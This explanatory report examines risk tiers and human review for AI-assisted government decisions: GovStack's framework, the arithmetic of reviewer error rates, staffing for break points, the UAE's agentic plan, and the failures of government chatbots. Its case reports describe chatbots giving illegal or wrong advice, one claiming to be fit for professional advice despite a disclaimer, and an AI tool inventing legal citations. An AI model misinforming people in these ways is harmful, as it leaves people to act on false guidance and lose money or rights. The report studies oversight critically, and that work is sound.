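# Risk tiers and human review for AI-assisted public decisions

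## Automated public decisions and what human review can add

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make, or help officials make, decisions about members of the public, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a visa or whose tax return an inspector examines. The software may apply statutory rules or make predictions. Governments have often responded to the risk of mistakes by requiring a person to check the output. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, called this requirement a centrepiece of efforts around the world to regulate such systems. A legal requirement to check the output does not ensure that the check corrects mistakes.

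GovStack, an international digital-government initiative, bases its three risk tiers on the division between informational services, transactional services and consequential decisions. A claim for income support can involve all three. Suppose a woman loses her job and asks the chatbot on the agency's website whether she can claim if her partner works. The chatbot is an informational service, which gives her an answer or a link and changes no records. A wrong answer may cost her money if she acts on it, but she can ask again or ask somebody else. She then fills in the form, uploads two payslips and gives her bank details. This is a transactional service, like an address change or a vehicle renewal. It changes the agency's records under settled rules that require little judgment, such as checking that a form is complete. Its typical failures are clerical, such as losing a form or filing it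 twice. Finally, the agency grants or refuses the claim. This is a consequential decision, meaning a decision on rights, money or status, and a wrong one may leave her unable to pay the rent.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* draws the line in nearly the same place. The Canadian rules cover software that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer, but not a chatbot that directs people to government websites or software that checks whether a claimant has filled in every mandatory field.

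An administrative decision is a decision by an authorised public body that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The definition in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires the official to act under powers that come from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative. The Government of Canada counts the launch of an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, so a program that helps select someone for a formal investigation contributes to such a decision before anybody has refused that person anything. The government also treats a decision as partly automated when an officer makes it but a program supplied a score, a recommendation or a summary of the file. By that definition, many decisions that officials regard as their own are partly automated.

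The person named as the decision-maker is responsible for an automated decision but need not have looked at the case. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a direction to drafters of Australia's federal statutes, requires a law that lets a computer decide to nominate a natural person as the decision-maker. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, gives the secretary of the department as an example.

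### Rules, scores, language models and agents

A fixed-rule system applies conditions written in advance, such as a payment formula in legislation. It produces the same answer every time it is given the same facts, and anyone who can read the rules can check that answer. It is poorly suited to decisions that involve discretion. When a statute requires an official to judge whether someone is a "fit and proper person", the facts alone do not determine the answer, because the official must decide how much weight to give each of them. In 2004, Australia's Administrative Review Council took the view that systems that make decisions, rather than help a person make them, are generally suitable only for matters without discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman still tells agencies to get outside legal advice before automating any discretion.

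Fixed rules also become outdated when the law changes. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported on automatic cancellations of income support made without considering the job seeker's circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's notice of the investigation, *Automation*, is subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". Such a fault affects everyone in the same position at once.

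A risk score is a number or colour rating by which a system ranks a person or case for attention. Usually a program estimates it from past cases, so the score describes people who resemble the claimant on whatever characteristics the agency recorded. It will be wrong about some of them even when the program works exactly as its designers intended. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, and in practice they frequently followed the tool, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, is the watchdog for the EU institutions' own use of personal data.)

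A language model produces text, such as a summary of the woman's file or a draft of the letter refusing her, and that text can be fluent but false. Mondaq's *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a legal commentary, describes how an arbitrator in Quebec used an AI tool to draft the reasons for rejecting a health-care provider's claim of about $1.2 million. The reasons cited articles and four decisions that did not exist, and the Quebec Superior Court set the award aside. A summary can contain similar fabrications, and an official who reads only the summary has no way to notice them.

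An AI agent can act through other software as well as produce text. It might fetch the woman's tax record, compare it with her payslips and enter a payment, and it can make a mistake at any of those steps. Agents often leave a trace of their reasoning and actions for people to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on such traces. Participants using the existing display, a verbose list of steps with summaries in between, missed small errors that had a real effect on the result.

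### Where a person can step in

In human review, an official examines a system's output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. An agency can place the official at any of four points in the process, and the official will miss different problems at each.

An official can review a case before the decision takes effect, at a break point that the case cannot pass until a person has acted on it. The EDPS regards oversight at this stage as potentially the most consequential, because the official can still prevent the harm. The reviewer can notice something peculiar to one file, such as a payslip that belongs to the claimant's partner. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) gives some support for this from child welfare, where call workers seem to have used other information to identify high-risk cases that a miscalculated score had understated. But a reviewer sees one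 file at a time, so if a coding error makes the program refuse people with foreign bank accounts, each refusal looks ordinary. A break point also protects only the cases that reach it. If the program selects which claims are doubtful enough for review, no one checks the wrong decisions it rates as certain. The EDPS also warns agencies not to rely on a system to refer unusual cases, since even one that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for doing so.

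Monitoring tracks totals, such as refusals per day, refusals by region and payments by size. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this systemic oversight and distinguishes it from correcting single outputs in real time. Its examples include watching for model drift (a change in a model's performance over time) and checking whether a system treats groups fairly across many decisions. Someone watching the totals could see that refusals are concentrated among holders of foreign accounts. With the "stop-the-line" authority that the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends, that person could halt the whole system. But one woman's wrongful refusal would not be visible in the totals, and a fault present since the first day may not be either, because the chart shows no change. Monitors also need what *Data Governance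 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one, and it is not obvious where an agency would get it.

In sampling, an auditor draws some finished cases, decides each one again from scratch and compares the results. The EDPS suggests a defined rate, with 10% as its example, and a mix of positive and negative outcomes. The sample needs positive outcomes because people do not contest money they have received, so appeals will hardly ever reveal a claim that the agency should have refused. A random sample also lets the agency estimate its error rate, provided the auditor can recognise an error. But sampling happens too late to prevent errors in the sampled cases, and it does not correct errors in other cases unless the agency reopens them. Small samples can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a random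 sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it.

An appeal brings in the person who knows most about the case. The woman knows whose payslip it was. In Quebec, the losing side's lawyers discovered the invented authorities. But a claimant has to learn that there was a decision, understand it well enough to see the mistake, and find the time and help to contest it, perhaps while having no income. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that errors are rare. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also observes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, so an agency that relies on appeals to find its mistakes may face growing delays.

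### The arithmetic of review

Three numbers determine what a check before the decision does to the error rate. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Errors that survive the check make up e(1−d) of all cases, and errors that reviewers introduce make up (1−e)f. So:

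final error rate = e(1−d) + (1−e)f

The override rate is the share of system outputs that reviewers change, for better or worse. It equals ed + (1−e)f.

Suppose an agency handles 10,000 claims with a system that gets 10% of them wrong. Reviewers check every claim, correcting 30% of the wrong outputs and wrongly changing 2% of the correct ones. They fix 300 of the 1,000 errors, leaving 700, and introduce 180 new errors among the 9,000 correct outputs. The total is now 880 errors, or 8.8%. The reviewers have changed 480 outputs, an override rate of 4.8%, for a net gain of 120 correct decisions.

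Now the agency improves the system until it errs on only 1% of claims, and keeps the same reviewers. Out of 10,000 claims, they correct 30 of the 100 errors but wrongly change 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs. Their review raises the error rate from 1% to 2.68%.

Review therefore reduces errors only if ed exceeds (1−e)f, which means the system's error rate must be above f/(d+f). For these reviewers, that threshold is 6.25%. As a system improves, reviewers have to catch a larger share of its errors or override a smaller share of its correct outputs for review to keep reducing errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes in its survey of the research that people do override accurate outputs when they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

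An override rate alone does not show whether review works. The first, third and fourth rows below have the same one.

| System errors (e) | Errors corrected (d) | Correct outputs spoiled (f) | Override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 30% | 2% | 2.28% | 2.68% |
| 10% | 48% | 0% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 0% | 5.33% | 4.8% | 14.8% |

A very low override rate is also hard to interpret. The system may be nearly perfect, or reviewers may be approving its outputs without checking them. The EDPS rightly lists override frequency and error detection rate as separate measures, because an agency can only measure the detection rate, *d*, if it knows which outputs were wrong. It can find out by sampling cases afterwards, or by planting simulated anomalies among the real cases and recording how officials respond, which the EDPS also recommends. Planted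 errors give an estimate of *d*, but estimating *f* requires cases that the agency knows to be right.

The formula counts every error as equally bad, and governments may reasonably disagree. Suppose reviewers look only at refusals, so that *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong. Each refusal they overturn then either restores a rightful claim or grants a payment to someone who did not qualify. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewers in the example prevent as much harm as they cause if a wrongful refusal is 6.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment. People who have seen a family lose its income may think a wrongful refusal is much worse than that.

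The share *d* can also combine two separate steps, finding an error and fixing it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates mistakes in US food benefits, assumes that an AI system flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. Together, these steps fix 64% of detectable errors. Some types of error remain undetectable to the AI. When reviewers corrected only 60% of flagged errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI-guided review alone, and 24 did so when ordinary review of unflagged cases continued alongside it. At 100%, the figures were 21 and 27. In the combined arrangement, a failed correction did more damage than a missed flag, because flagged cases got no second review, while unflagged cases could still get an ordinary one. Because all of these rates are assumptions, the simulation can compare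 arrangements but cannot show how well real reviewers perform.

Two habits of reviewers affect *d* and *f*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. It lowers *d*, but it also lowers *f*, because an official who changes fewer outputs spoils fewer correct ones. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on US public benefits, want agencies to give reviewers continuing training and support to counter it. Selective adherence is the habit of following a system's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes, and an average can hide it. For example, an official who distrusts young claimants might correct the system's errors against older people but accept the same errors against the young. The overall *d* could then be respectable even though *d* for young claimants, who most need the check, was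 close to zero. Researchers have tested for both habits in experiments with officials.

### Questions to ask about a reviewer

Where an agency points to an official who has the last word, it is worth asking what that official had to work with.

An assessment of human review starts with whether the reviewer saw the claimant's evidence and the grounds for the output, or just a colour on a screen. More explanation does not always help. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments less accurately when given wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations.

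Agencies typically automate to decide faster, but giving reviewers enough time to check each case properly uses up time that automation was meant to save. The EDPS proposes a maximum for reviewers' workload in each shift.

What human review can add depends partly on whether the reviewer has the authority to change the output immediately and without anyone else's approval. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that reviewers at the child-welfare hotline would have needed a supervisor's approval to override many of the cases with wrong scores.

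Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had formal power to change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Performance metrics can also discourage overrides. If an agency measures its staff by cases closed, spending twenty minutes on an override rather than one minute on an approval counts against the official. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes it a condition of real authority that overriding "carries no career cost under a throughput metric".

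## GovStack's three tiers for government services used by AI agents

Estonia, Germany, the International Telecommunication Union (a United Nations agency) and the Digital Impact Alliance launched GovStack in 2020, according to the German development ministry's BMZ Digital page *Building blocks for digital administration*. A committee of the founding partners' representatives approves its main actions. GovStack writes specifications for what its *Introduction* calls building blocks, which are reusable software components that a government can combine instead of commissioning every system from scratch.

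The three tiers come from GovStack's *AI Readiness Guide*, which is guidance, not law. The guide's *Conclusion* calls the framework "designed to evolve" and invites architects and policymakers to contribute to the next version. GovStack's *Technical Step-by-Step Implementation Guide* is firmer, calling its engineering steps "not suggestions but structural requirements". But GovStack has no power over governments or suppliers, so the steps become requirements only where a government adopts them, for example by contract. GovStack's *Roadmap Recommendations* proposes that every future tender include a clause requiring the supplier's system to comply with GovStack requirements, which would bind any supplier that signed it.

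GovStack wrote the guide because it expects the main user of a government service to be an AI agent acting for a person, rather than the person at a screen. At present, a new parent may have to give the same facts to the civil registry, the tax authority and the social security office. GovStack's *The Strategic Shift to Agent-Based Infrastructure* says that software dealing directly with software could push the cost of each transaction toward zero. It also warns that a wrongly denied benefit will probably cost more to correct than the automation saved, once legal costs and lost public trust are counted. If so, an agency has a financial as well as a moral reason to spend more on controls where a mistake does more damage.

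### The tiers and their controls

GovStack's *The Governance Model* sets out the classification:

| Tier | Risk | GovStack's examples | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Low | Public transit schedules, library catalogues | Transport encryption (TLS) and basic access logs; agents may compose answers freely |
| Transactional | Medium | Address changes, vehicle renewal | Login at authenticator assurance level 2 (AAL2) for the person delegating to the agent; idempotency |
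| Decision-Making | High | Welfare grants, visa approvals, tax audits | A logic trace or policy identifier attached to the decision; a compulsory break point before commit |

The informational controls protect the connection and record who used the service. Transport encryption stops an outsider from reading or altering an answer on its way to the user, but it does not affect whether the answer is true.

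For transactional services, the controls are meant to prevent impersonation and duplicate transactions. AAL2 requires two separate proofs that the account holder is present, and idempotency means that an agent that resends a renewal after losing its connection does not pay twice.

For consequential decisions, GovStack's controls apply to the content of the decision. One is listed as "logic trace/policy ID", and the slash leaves it unclear whether either one alone is enough. In the case of the woman who lost her job and claimed income support, a policy ID would show the officer that the system had applied the household income limit. A logic trace would show that the system had counted two payslips as hers and added them together, and the officer could then notice that one belongs to her partner. With only the policy ID, the officer would have to redo the calculation to find the mistake.

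A trace is also more reliable from some systems than from others. In a fixed-rule system, the trace can be the calculation itself. A language model's account of its reasoning is more generated text, which may not match the process that produced the output.

In addition to the tiers, GovStack recommends keeping records that would help later investigators. GovStack's *The Goals* calls for an unalterable audit trail for every automated action. The trail would link what the user wanted, which agent acted, why the system decided as it did and what happened. For very sensitive dealings, GovStack recommends a "secure message room", in which the citizen, the agent and the officer each sign their messages cryptographically. The signatures would settle disputes about who sent what, but not about whether the decision was correct.

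### Policy as code

Policy as code means writing a rule as a program that checks every request, rather than as a document that staff must read and apply. GovStack's example is a rule that an agency must keep data for five years. If the rule exists only as a PDF, an official who has never opened it can delete a record in the third year, and so can an AI agent acting on a mistaken instruction.

In the coded version, the rule operates at the API gateway, the entry point through which other software reaches the agency's systems. Suppose an agent asks to delete a record created in March 2024. The gateway passes the request to a policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent, an existing program that GovStack suggests. The engine compares the record's creation date with the current date and rejects the request until March 2029. The rejected request never reaches the database, so the record is kept even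 if nobody at the agency remembers the rule.

This works well because comparing two dates settles the question. A gateway can also check whether a delegation covers the action an agent is attempting, or whether a payment is below a ceiling. It can enforce the break point by refusing to commit any welfare grant that lacks an officer's signed approval, which would prevent a hurried manager or a faulty agent from skipping the approval step. But the gateway can only detect that an approval exists, so an officer who clicks "approve" after four seconds passes the same test as one who has read the whole file.

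### What happens at a break point

Committing a change makes it permanent in the database. An agency can discard a draft decision before then without having to undo anything, but once the decision is committed, a refusal letter may already have been sent.

In the income-support case, an agent collects the claim form, payslips and tax record, and drafts a refusal. The system stores the draft as pending, so no letter goes out and the claimant's entitlement does not change. The agent opens a ticket in the case-management software that officers already use, then goes dormant. An officer opens the ticket and sees the payslips and the income rule beside the draft. She can approve the refusal, change it or reject it. She spots the partner's name on a payslip and changes the refusal to a grant. Her decision reactivates the agent, which commits the grant and logs it. The log needs to contain both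 the draft and the final version so that the agency can calculate its override rate.

Much of this sequence follows the handover protocol in the *Roadmap Recommendations*. GovStack asks for the ticket to include the transaction history and the reason for the handover, but does not mention the underlying evidence. An agency would have to address this difference, because an officer who received only what the protocol lists might never see the payslips.

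The trigger also differs, because in the protocol an agent pauses when its confidence drops below a set threshold. The break point for consequential decisions has to stop every case, including cases where the agent is confident but wrong, which a threshold would let through.

The agent, not the officer, finalises the process, so the gateway should check that what the agent writes to the database is identical to what the officer approved.

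### How many officers it takes

The number of officers an agency needs equals cases per day times minutes per case, divided by the minutes each officer can spend reviewing each day. Assume 10,000 cases a day and six hours (360 minutes) of daily reviewing per officer.

| Minutes per case | Cases per officer per day | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 24 | 417 |
| 5 | 72 | 139 |
| 1 | 360 | 28 |

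These figures count only officers who are at work. If each officer is away for 40 of 260 working days, the 15-minute pace requires about 493 officers on the payroll.

In 15 minutes, an officer can open the payslips, compare them with the claim form, look up the rule and follow the trace from one to the other, but probably can't also phone the claimant or her former employer. In five minutes, the officer can check one or two documents and has to guess where the mistake is likely to be. In one minute, the officer can read perhaps 250 words, which is enough for a summary and a recommendation. The officer may notice an impossible date or an empty field, but not that the summary misreports a payslip.

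Fast review can still look efficient. Suppose 5% of the system's outputs are wrong, or 500 a day, and officers correct 60% of the errors when they spend 15 minutes on each case but only 10% when they spend one minute. (These rates are invented.) The 417 officers doing 15-minute reviews would correct 300 errors a day, or about 0.7 each, while the 28 doing one-minute reviews would correct 50, or about 1.8 each. A manager who looked at corrections per officer would choose the one-minute check, and 450 people a day would get a wrong decision instead of 200, not counting any errors the officers introduced.

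A small review team also leaves the agency dependent on the AI system. GovStack's *Principles for AI Implementations* requires essential services to keep running when an AI component fails. If the AI failed, 28 people used to approving summaries could not decide 10,000 claims by themselves. The agency would need fixed-rule software that could decide them, or many more officers.

### Review at machine speed

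*The Governance Model* appears to contradict itself on human oversight. GovStack writes that, when agents interact at machine speed, human oversight "cannot effectively occur during the transaction", but in the same chapter it requires a human break point for welfare grants and visas. Taken literally, the first statement rules out the break point.

Both can hold if a single decision takes two transactions. In the first, which may take a fraction of a second, the agent submits the case and the system stores a pending decision. After that transaction ends, the officer works on the case at human speed, and a later transaction commits the result. Nobody has to monitor messages between machines in real time. GovStack's handover protocol allows for this, since the agent can wait "minutes or days" without blocking the infrastructure.

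Human review removes most of the speed that agents were supposed to bring to consequential decisions, and it creates a queue. If an agency hires 28 officers assuming that each case takes one minute, but cases take 15, the officers clear 672 cases a day while the backlog grows by 9,328. After ten working days, more than 93,000 people are waiting. The agency can keep the review as designed only by recruiting more officers. Its other options are to tell officers to hurry or to decide that some cases don't belong in the top tier.

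The hold must also cover every connected system. GovStack wants services to link up around life events such as losing a job, so that one agent's output can immediately become another's input. Suppose a housing agency's agent reads the pending refusal of income support and stops the claimant's rent subsidy. The officer later overturns the refusal, but the rent has already gone unpaid. To prevent this, other systems must either be unable to read a pending decision or treat the case as undecided.

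### Services that straddle tiers

GovStack's table classifies services by example and lists an address change as medium-risk, but an address change can stop a benefit. Suppose a council pays housing support only to people who live in its area. A tenant reports that she has moved to a flat across the boundary, and the address service notifies the benefits system, which ends her payments. She may have moved for only six weeks while her landlord repaired a leak, and the council's rules may allow for that. But no officer has reviewed the case, because the process began as a transactional service.

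GovStack's "one capability" rule for service boundaries helps somewhat. Each building block does a single thing, which an architect should be able to describe without the word "and". GovStack accepts "Calculates tax liability" as a valid unit and rejects "Handles user login and processes tax filings". If every service were that narrow, classifying services would be almost the same as classifying actions. But "changes an address" also passes the test, and the harm comes from what another service does with the new address, which the rule doesn't cover.

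It would be better to commit the address change immediately and hold only the decision to stop the benefit. If an agency moved all address changes into the top tier, officers would have to review every ordinary house move to find the few that affect a payment, and everyone who moved would wait for an update. The tier should depend on an action's effect on a person, wherever in the chain that effect occurs. This takes more work than sorting a list of services, because the agency needs a map of which changes in one system trigger decisions in another. *The Governance Model* does not call for such a map.

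Vehicle renewal, GovStack's other medium-risk example, has the same problem. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM, describes a virtual assistant at Dubai's transport authority that can take payment for a driver's fines before renewing the vehicle's registration. This is convenient for most drivers, but if a driver disputes a fine, refusing to renew until she pays would be a consequential decision about whether she may use her car.

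Even within the top tier, it can be unclear where the break point falls. GovStack lists "tax audits" without specifying whether an officer must approve the selection of a taxpayer for audit, the bill that follows, or both.

### What the reviewer must do

*The Governance Model* specifies when a person must act, but not which evidence the officer must examine, how long the examination should take or whether she has to record her reasons.

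GovStack does not explain this. The most charitable explanation for the missing legal tests is that GovStack writes for software architects in many countries, and national law determines what an officer must check before granting a visa. But that does not explain why it also omits requirements that would apply almost anywhere, such as putting the original evidence on the officer's screen. The same guide is detailed on other matters. It specifies a format for error messages and tells architects to use fixed lists of values instead of free text.

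GovStack may have left the reviewer's job out because it is hard to turn into a technical specification. In the guide's *Conclusion*, GovStack argues that governments must engineer trust, and that agencies will share data more readily when they can "mathematically verify" who used it and why. Software can verify that an officer opened a document. A gateway could also reject any approval where the officer had not opened the evidence or had given no reason. Those conditions would end the four-second approval, and they seem worth having. But an officer with 360 cases to clear can open a payslip without reading it and paste in the same reason each time. To learn whether she is exercising judgement, the agency would have to test her, for instance by planting known errors among her cases.

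### The United Arab Emirates' plan

On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger use of AI agents, which are supposed to run half of the government's work by April 2028, with powers of "autonomous execution and decision-making". The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, says in the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, that AI models can already run a series of actions "without human intervention". The government promises a phased introduction, continuous assessment of performance and impact, and training for staff. The announcement sets no tiers that would separate, for example, timetables from visas, and it does not mention human review.

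According to the announcement, the government will judge its ministers and directors general on criteria that include their ability to adopt the change and their speed in implementing the new standards. A minister who added a 15-minute break point to welfare decisions would look slower, and the announcement includes no measure of accuracy that would count in the minister's favour.

In May the UAE cabinet chose the first services to convert. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* groups them into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. These groups are based on who uses a service, while GovStack's tiers are based on the consequences if it goes wrong. Services for residents could include both issuing a copy of a certificate and deciding whether someone may stay in the country.

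Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, called the plan reckless in an opinion article. They argue that an agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anybody notices, and that a chain of automated steps hides where the mistake began. Their examples are welfare and care systems that did serious harm. These are strong evidence against automating consequential decisions without an effective check, but they are less relevant to services such as renewing a trade licence. The Emirati services that WAM described in October as already converted were largely of that kind, including licence renewals and electricity activation. The government might reach 50% mainly through informational and transactional services. However, WAM also listed an AI assistant for tax auditing, which falls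 in GovStack's top tier, and wrote of maintaining human oversight "where required" without specifying where that is.

Staffing need not be an obstacle to human review. Federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. That averages about 844,000 a day. If 1.2% of them were consequential decisions, spending 15 minutes reviewing each of the roughly 10,000 a day would occupy 417 officers, or about 0.5% of the 80,000 federal employees whom the government plans to train in agentic AI. If the share were 10%, it would take about 3,500 officers. The number of officers needed depends heavily on which services the government counts as consequential, and a plan without tiers leaves that undecided.

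The official wording has since softened. On 25 November the cabinet approved a strategy to move half of operations, services and procedures to models "supported by" agentic AI, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The new phrase could cover either a system that supports an official or one that decides alone. The strategy also aims to cut the time that government operations take by at least half and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, with no baseline given for the second figure. The cabinet also approved a National AI Gateway, which will be the single secure point of access to the government's platform for agents. GovStack would have software enforce a break point at a gateway of this sort, but WAM's account does not mention any decision that must stop there for a person.

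## Informational services: government chatbots that gave wrong answers

GovStack's low-risk tier suits a bus timetable, because a passenger who gets the wrong time soon finds out and can catch the next bus. But informational services also include government chatbots that answer questions about wages, tax and benefits. Someone who follows a wrong answer from one of these can lose a lot of money and may not find out for years.

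### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, launched a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses.

Five months later, reporters tested the chatbot. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) describes answers stating that employers could take workers' tips and that landlords could reject tenants because of their source of income. Both are illegal in nearly all cases. Other answers gave the wrong minimum wage and stated that shops could refuse cash, which the city had banned in 2020. The questions were ordinary ones for anyone opening a restaurant, but the reporters chose them, so the tests do not give an error rate. The reporters also could not show how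 many owners had acted on the answers.

Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online while staff worked on it, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city added a warning not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

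The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). VICE's *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* reproduces the closing message, which announced the end of a "beta test" and directed visitors to the city's main website. The message did not warn past users that some answers had been wrong.

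### Six questions for Canada's tax chatbot

The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, answers general questions and has no access to individual accounts. For its report *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada asked Charlie six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six correctly. The auditors did not publish the wording of the questions or the names of the tools.

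Even six questions can show that some accuracy rates are unlikely. If Charlie answered 90% of questions like these correctly, it would have about a one in 800 chance of getting four or more of the six wrong. At 70% accuracy, the chance would be about 7%. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that Charlie had at one point met a 70% threshold in the agency's internal testing. The auditors' result casts doubt on that figure but does not refute it.

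The other tools' lead over Charlie is weak evidence that they are more accurate. If they correctly answered every question that Charlie did, they differed from it on only three questions. If each of those was equally likely to favour either side, all three would favour the other tools one time in eight. The test also provides little evidence about the current chatbot. The auditors tested a rule-based version, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), and the agency replaced it with a generative one in November 2025.

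The auditors also placed 167 test calls to the agency's telephone staff between February and May 2025. They separately assessed a sample of recorded calls from the public. The table compares how often staff answered general questions accurately in the two sets of calls.

| Subject | Auditors' test calls | Recorded calls from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% |
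| Business taxes | 54% | 80% |

Charlie's 33% is higher than staff's 17% on individual taxes, but well below their results on the other two subjects. Staff also did much better with questions from real callers, which suggests that the auditors' questions were harder and that Charlie, too, might have done better with typical ones. The figures for recorded calls are rough, however. The auditors sampled 51 calls per subject, and if about a fifth were general enquiries, as in the agency's calls overall, each percentage is based on about ten calls.

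### How a wrong answer becomes a loss

A restaurant owner who believed the MyCity chatbot and kept part of her waiters' tips would have broken the law. The waiters would have lost money even if they had never heard of the chatbot.

Other answers do harm by leading someone to do nothing. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that campaigns for taxpayers on low incomes, asked the UK government's chatbot whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot said that no tax would arise, according to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). But the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due. British taxpayers have 60 days to report and pay capital gains tax on residential property. Someone who trusted the answer could miss that deadline and owe penalties and interest as well as the tax.

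A wrong answer can also stop a person from claiming money. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes tests by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. One general-purpose model misstated who can get Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people raising a child whose parents have died, and an eligible carer who believed it would not have applied.

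This kind of loss is especially hard to detect. Suppose the agency's chatbot wrongly tells the woman who lost her job that she cannot claim while her partner works. If she never applies, the agency never makes a consequential decision about her, so an officer has no file to review and she has no refusal to appeal. She also has no reason to ask the chatbot again.

### Remedies for wrong official advice

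In New York, people who rely on wrong official advice usually have to bear the loss. State courts almost never hold a public body to its officials' mistakes if that would stop it from applying the law. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court let the city revoke part of a building permit issued in error, even though the developer had already started building. A restaurant owner who kept her waiters' tips because a chatbot with a disclaimer said she could would have a weaker case than that developer, and the waiters could still claim the tips from her.

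Canadian radio station CJME reported a tax lawyer's view that people who file their taxes incorrectly after bad advice from the tax agency's call centres have no legal recourse. They can ask the agency to cancel penalties and interest, which it has discretion to do, and its guidelines list incorrect information from the agency as a possible ground. But they still owe the tax itself, and they have to persuade the agency that it gave them the wrong information.

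Proving what a generative chatbot said can be difficult because its answers vary. When a tenants' lawyer asked MyCity whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, he got an unqualified no. The Markup's reporters then asked the same question twice, in the same words, and got two answers that differed drastically from his. LITRG sensibly advises people to take screenshots, but it would be better for the agency to offer every user a dated copy of the answer.

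Private companies can face a stricter rule than governments. When an Air Canada chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. Kevin Kim, the New York commissioner whose department worked on MyCity, said of the case at a March 2024 panel, "That can't happen to government." He meant that a city must not lose the public's trust, but his remark is also largely true of compensation, which governments generally do not have to pay in such cases.

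### GOV.UK Chat's accuracy

The British government has published fuller results for its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which draws its answers only from official guidance. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it roughly 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) puts its latest accuracy at 90%, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. Subject experts and automated tools rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard that applies to published guidance. Many answers fail because they cover only part of the question.

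The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) reports that the government added the chatbot to its app in March 2026 and that by mid-May it had handled more than 15,000 questions at the same level of performance. At that level, up to 1,500 of the answers would have fallen short of the standard.

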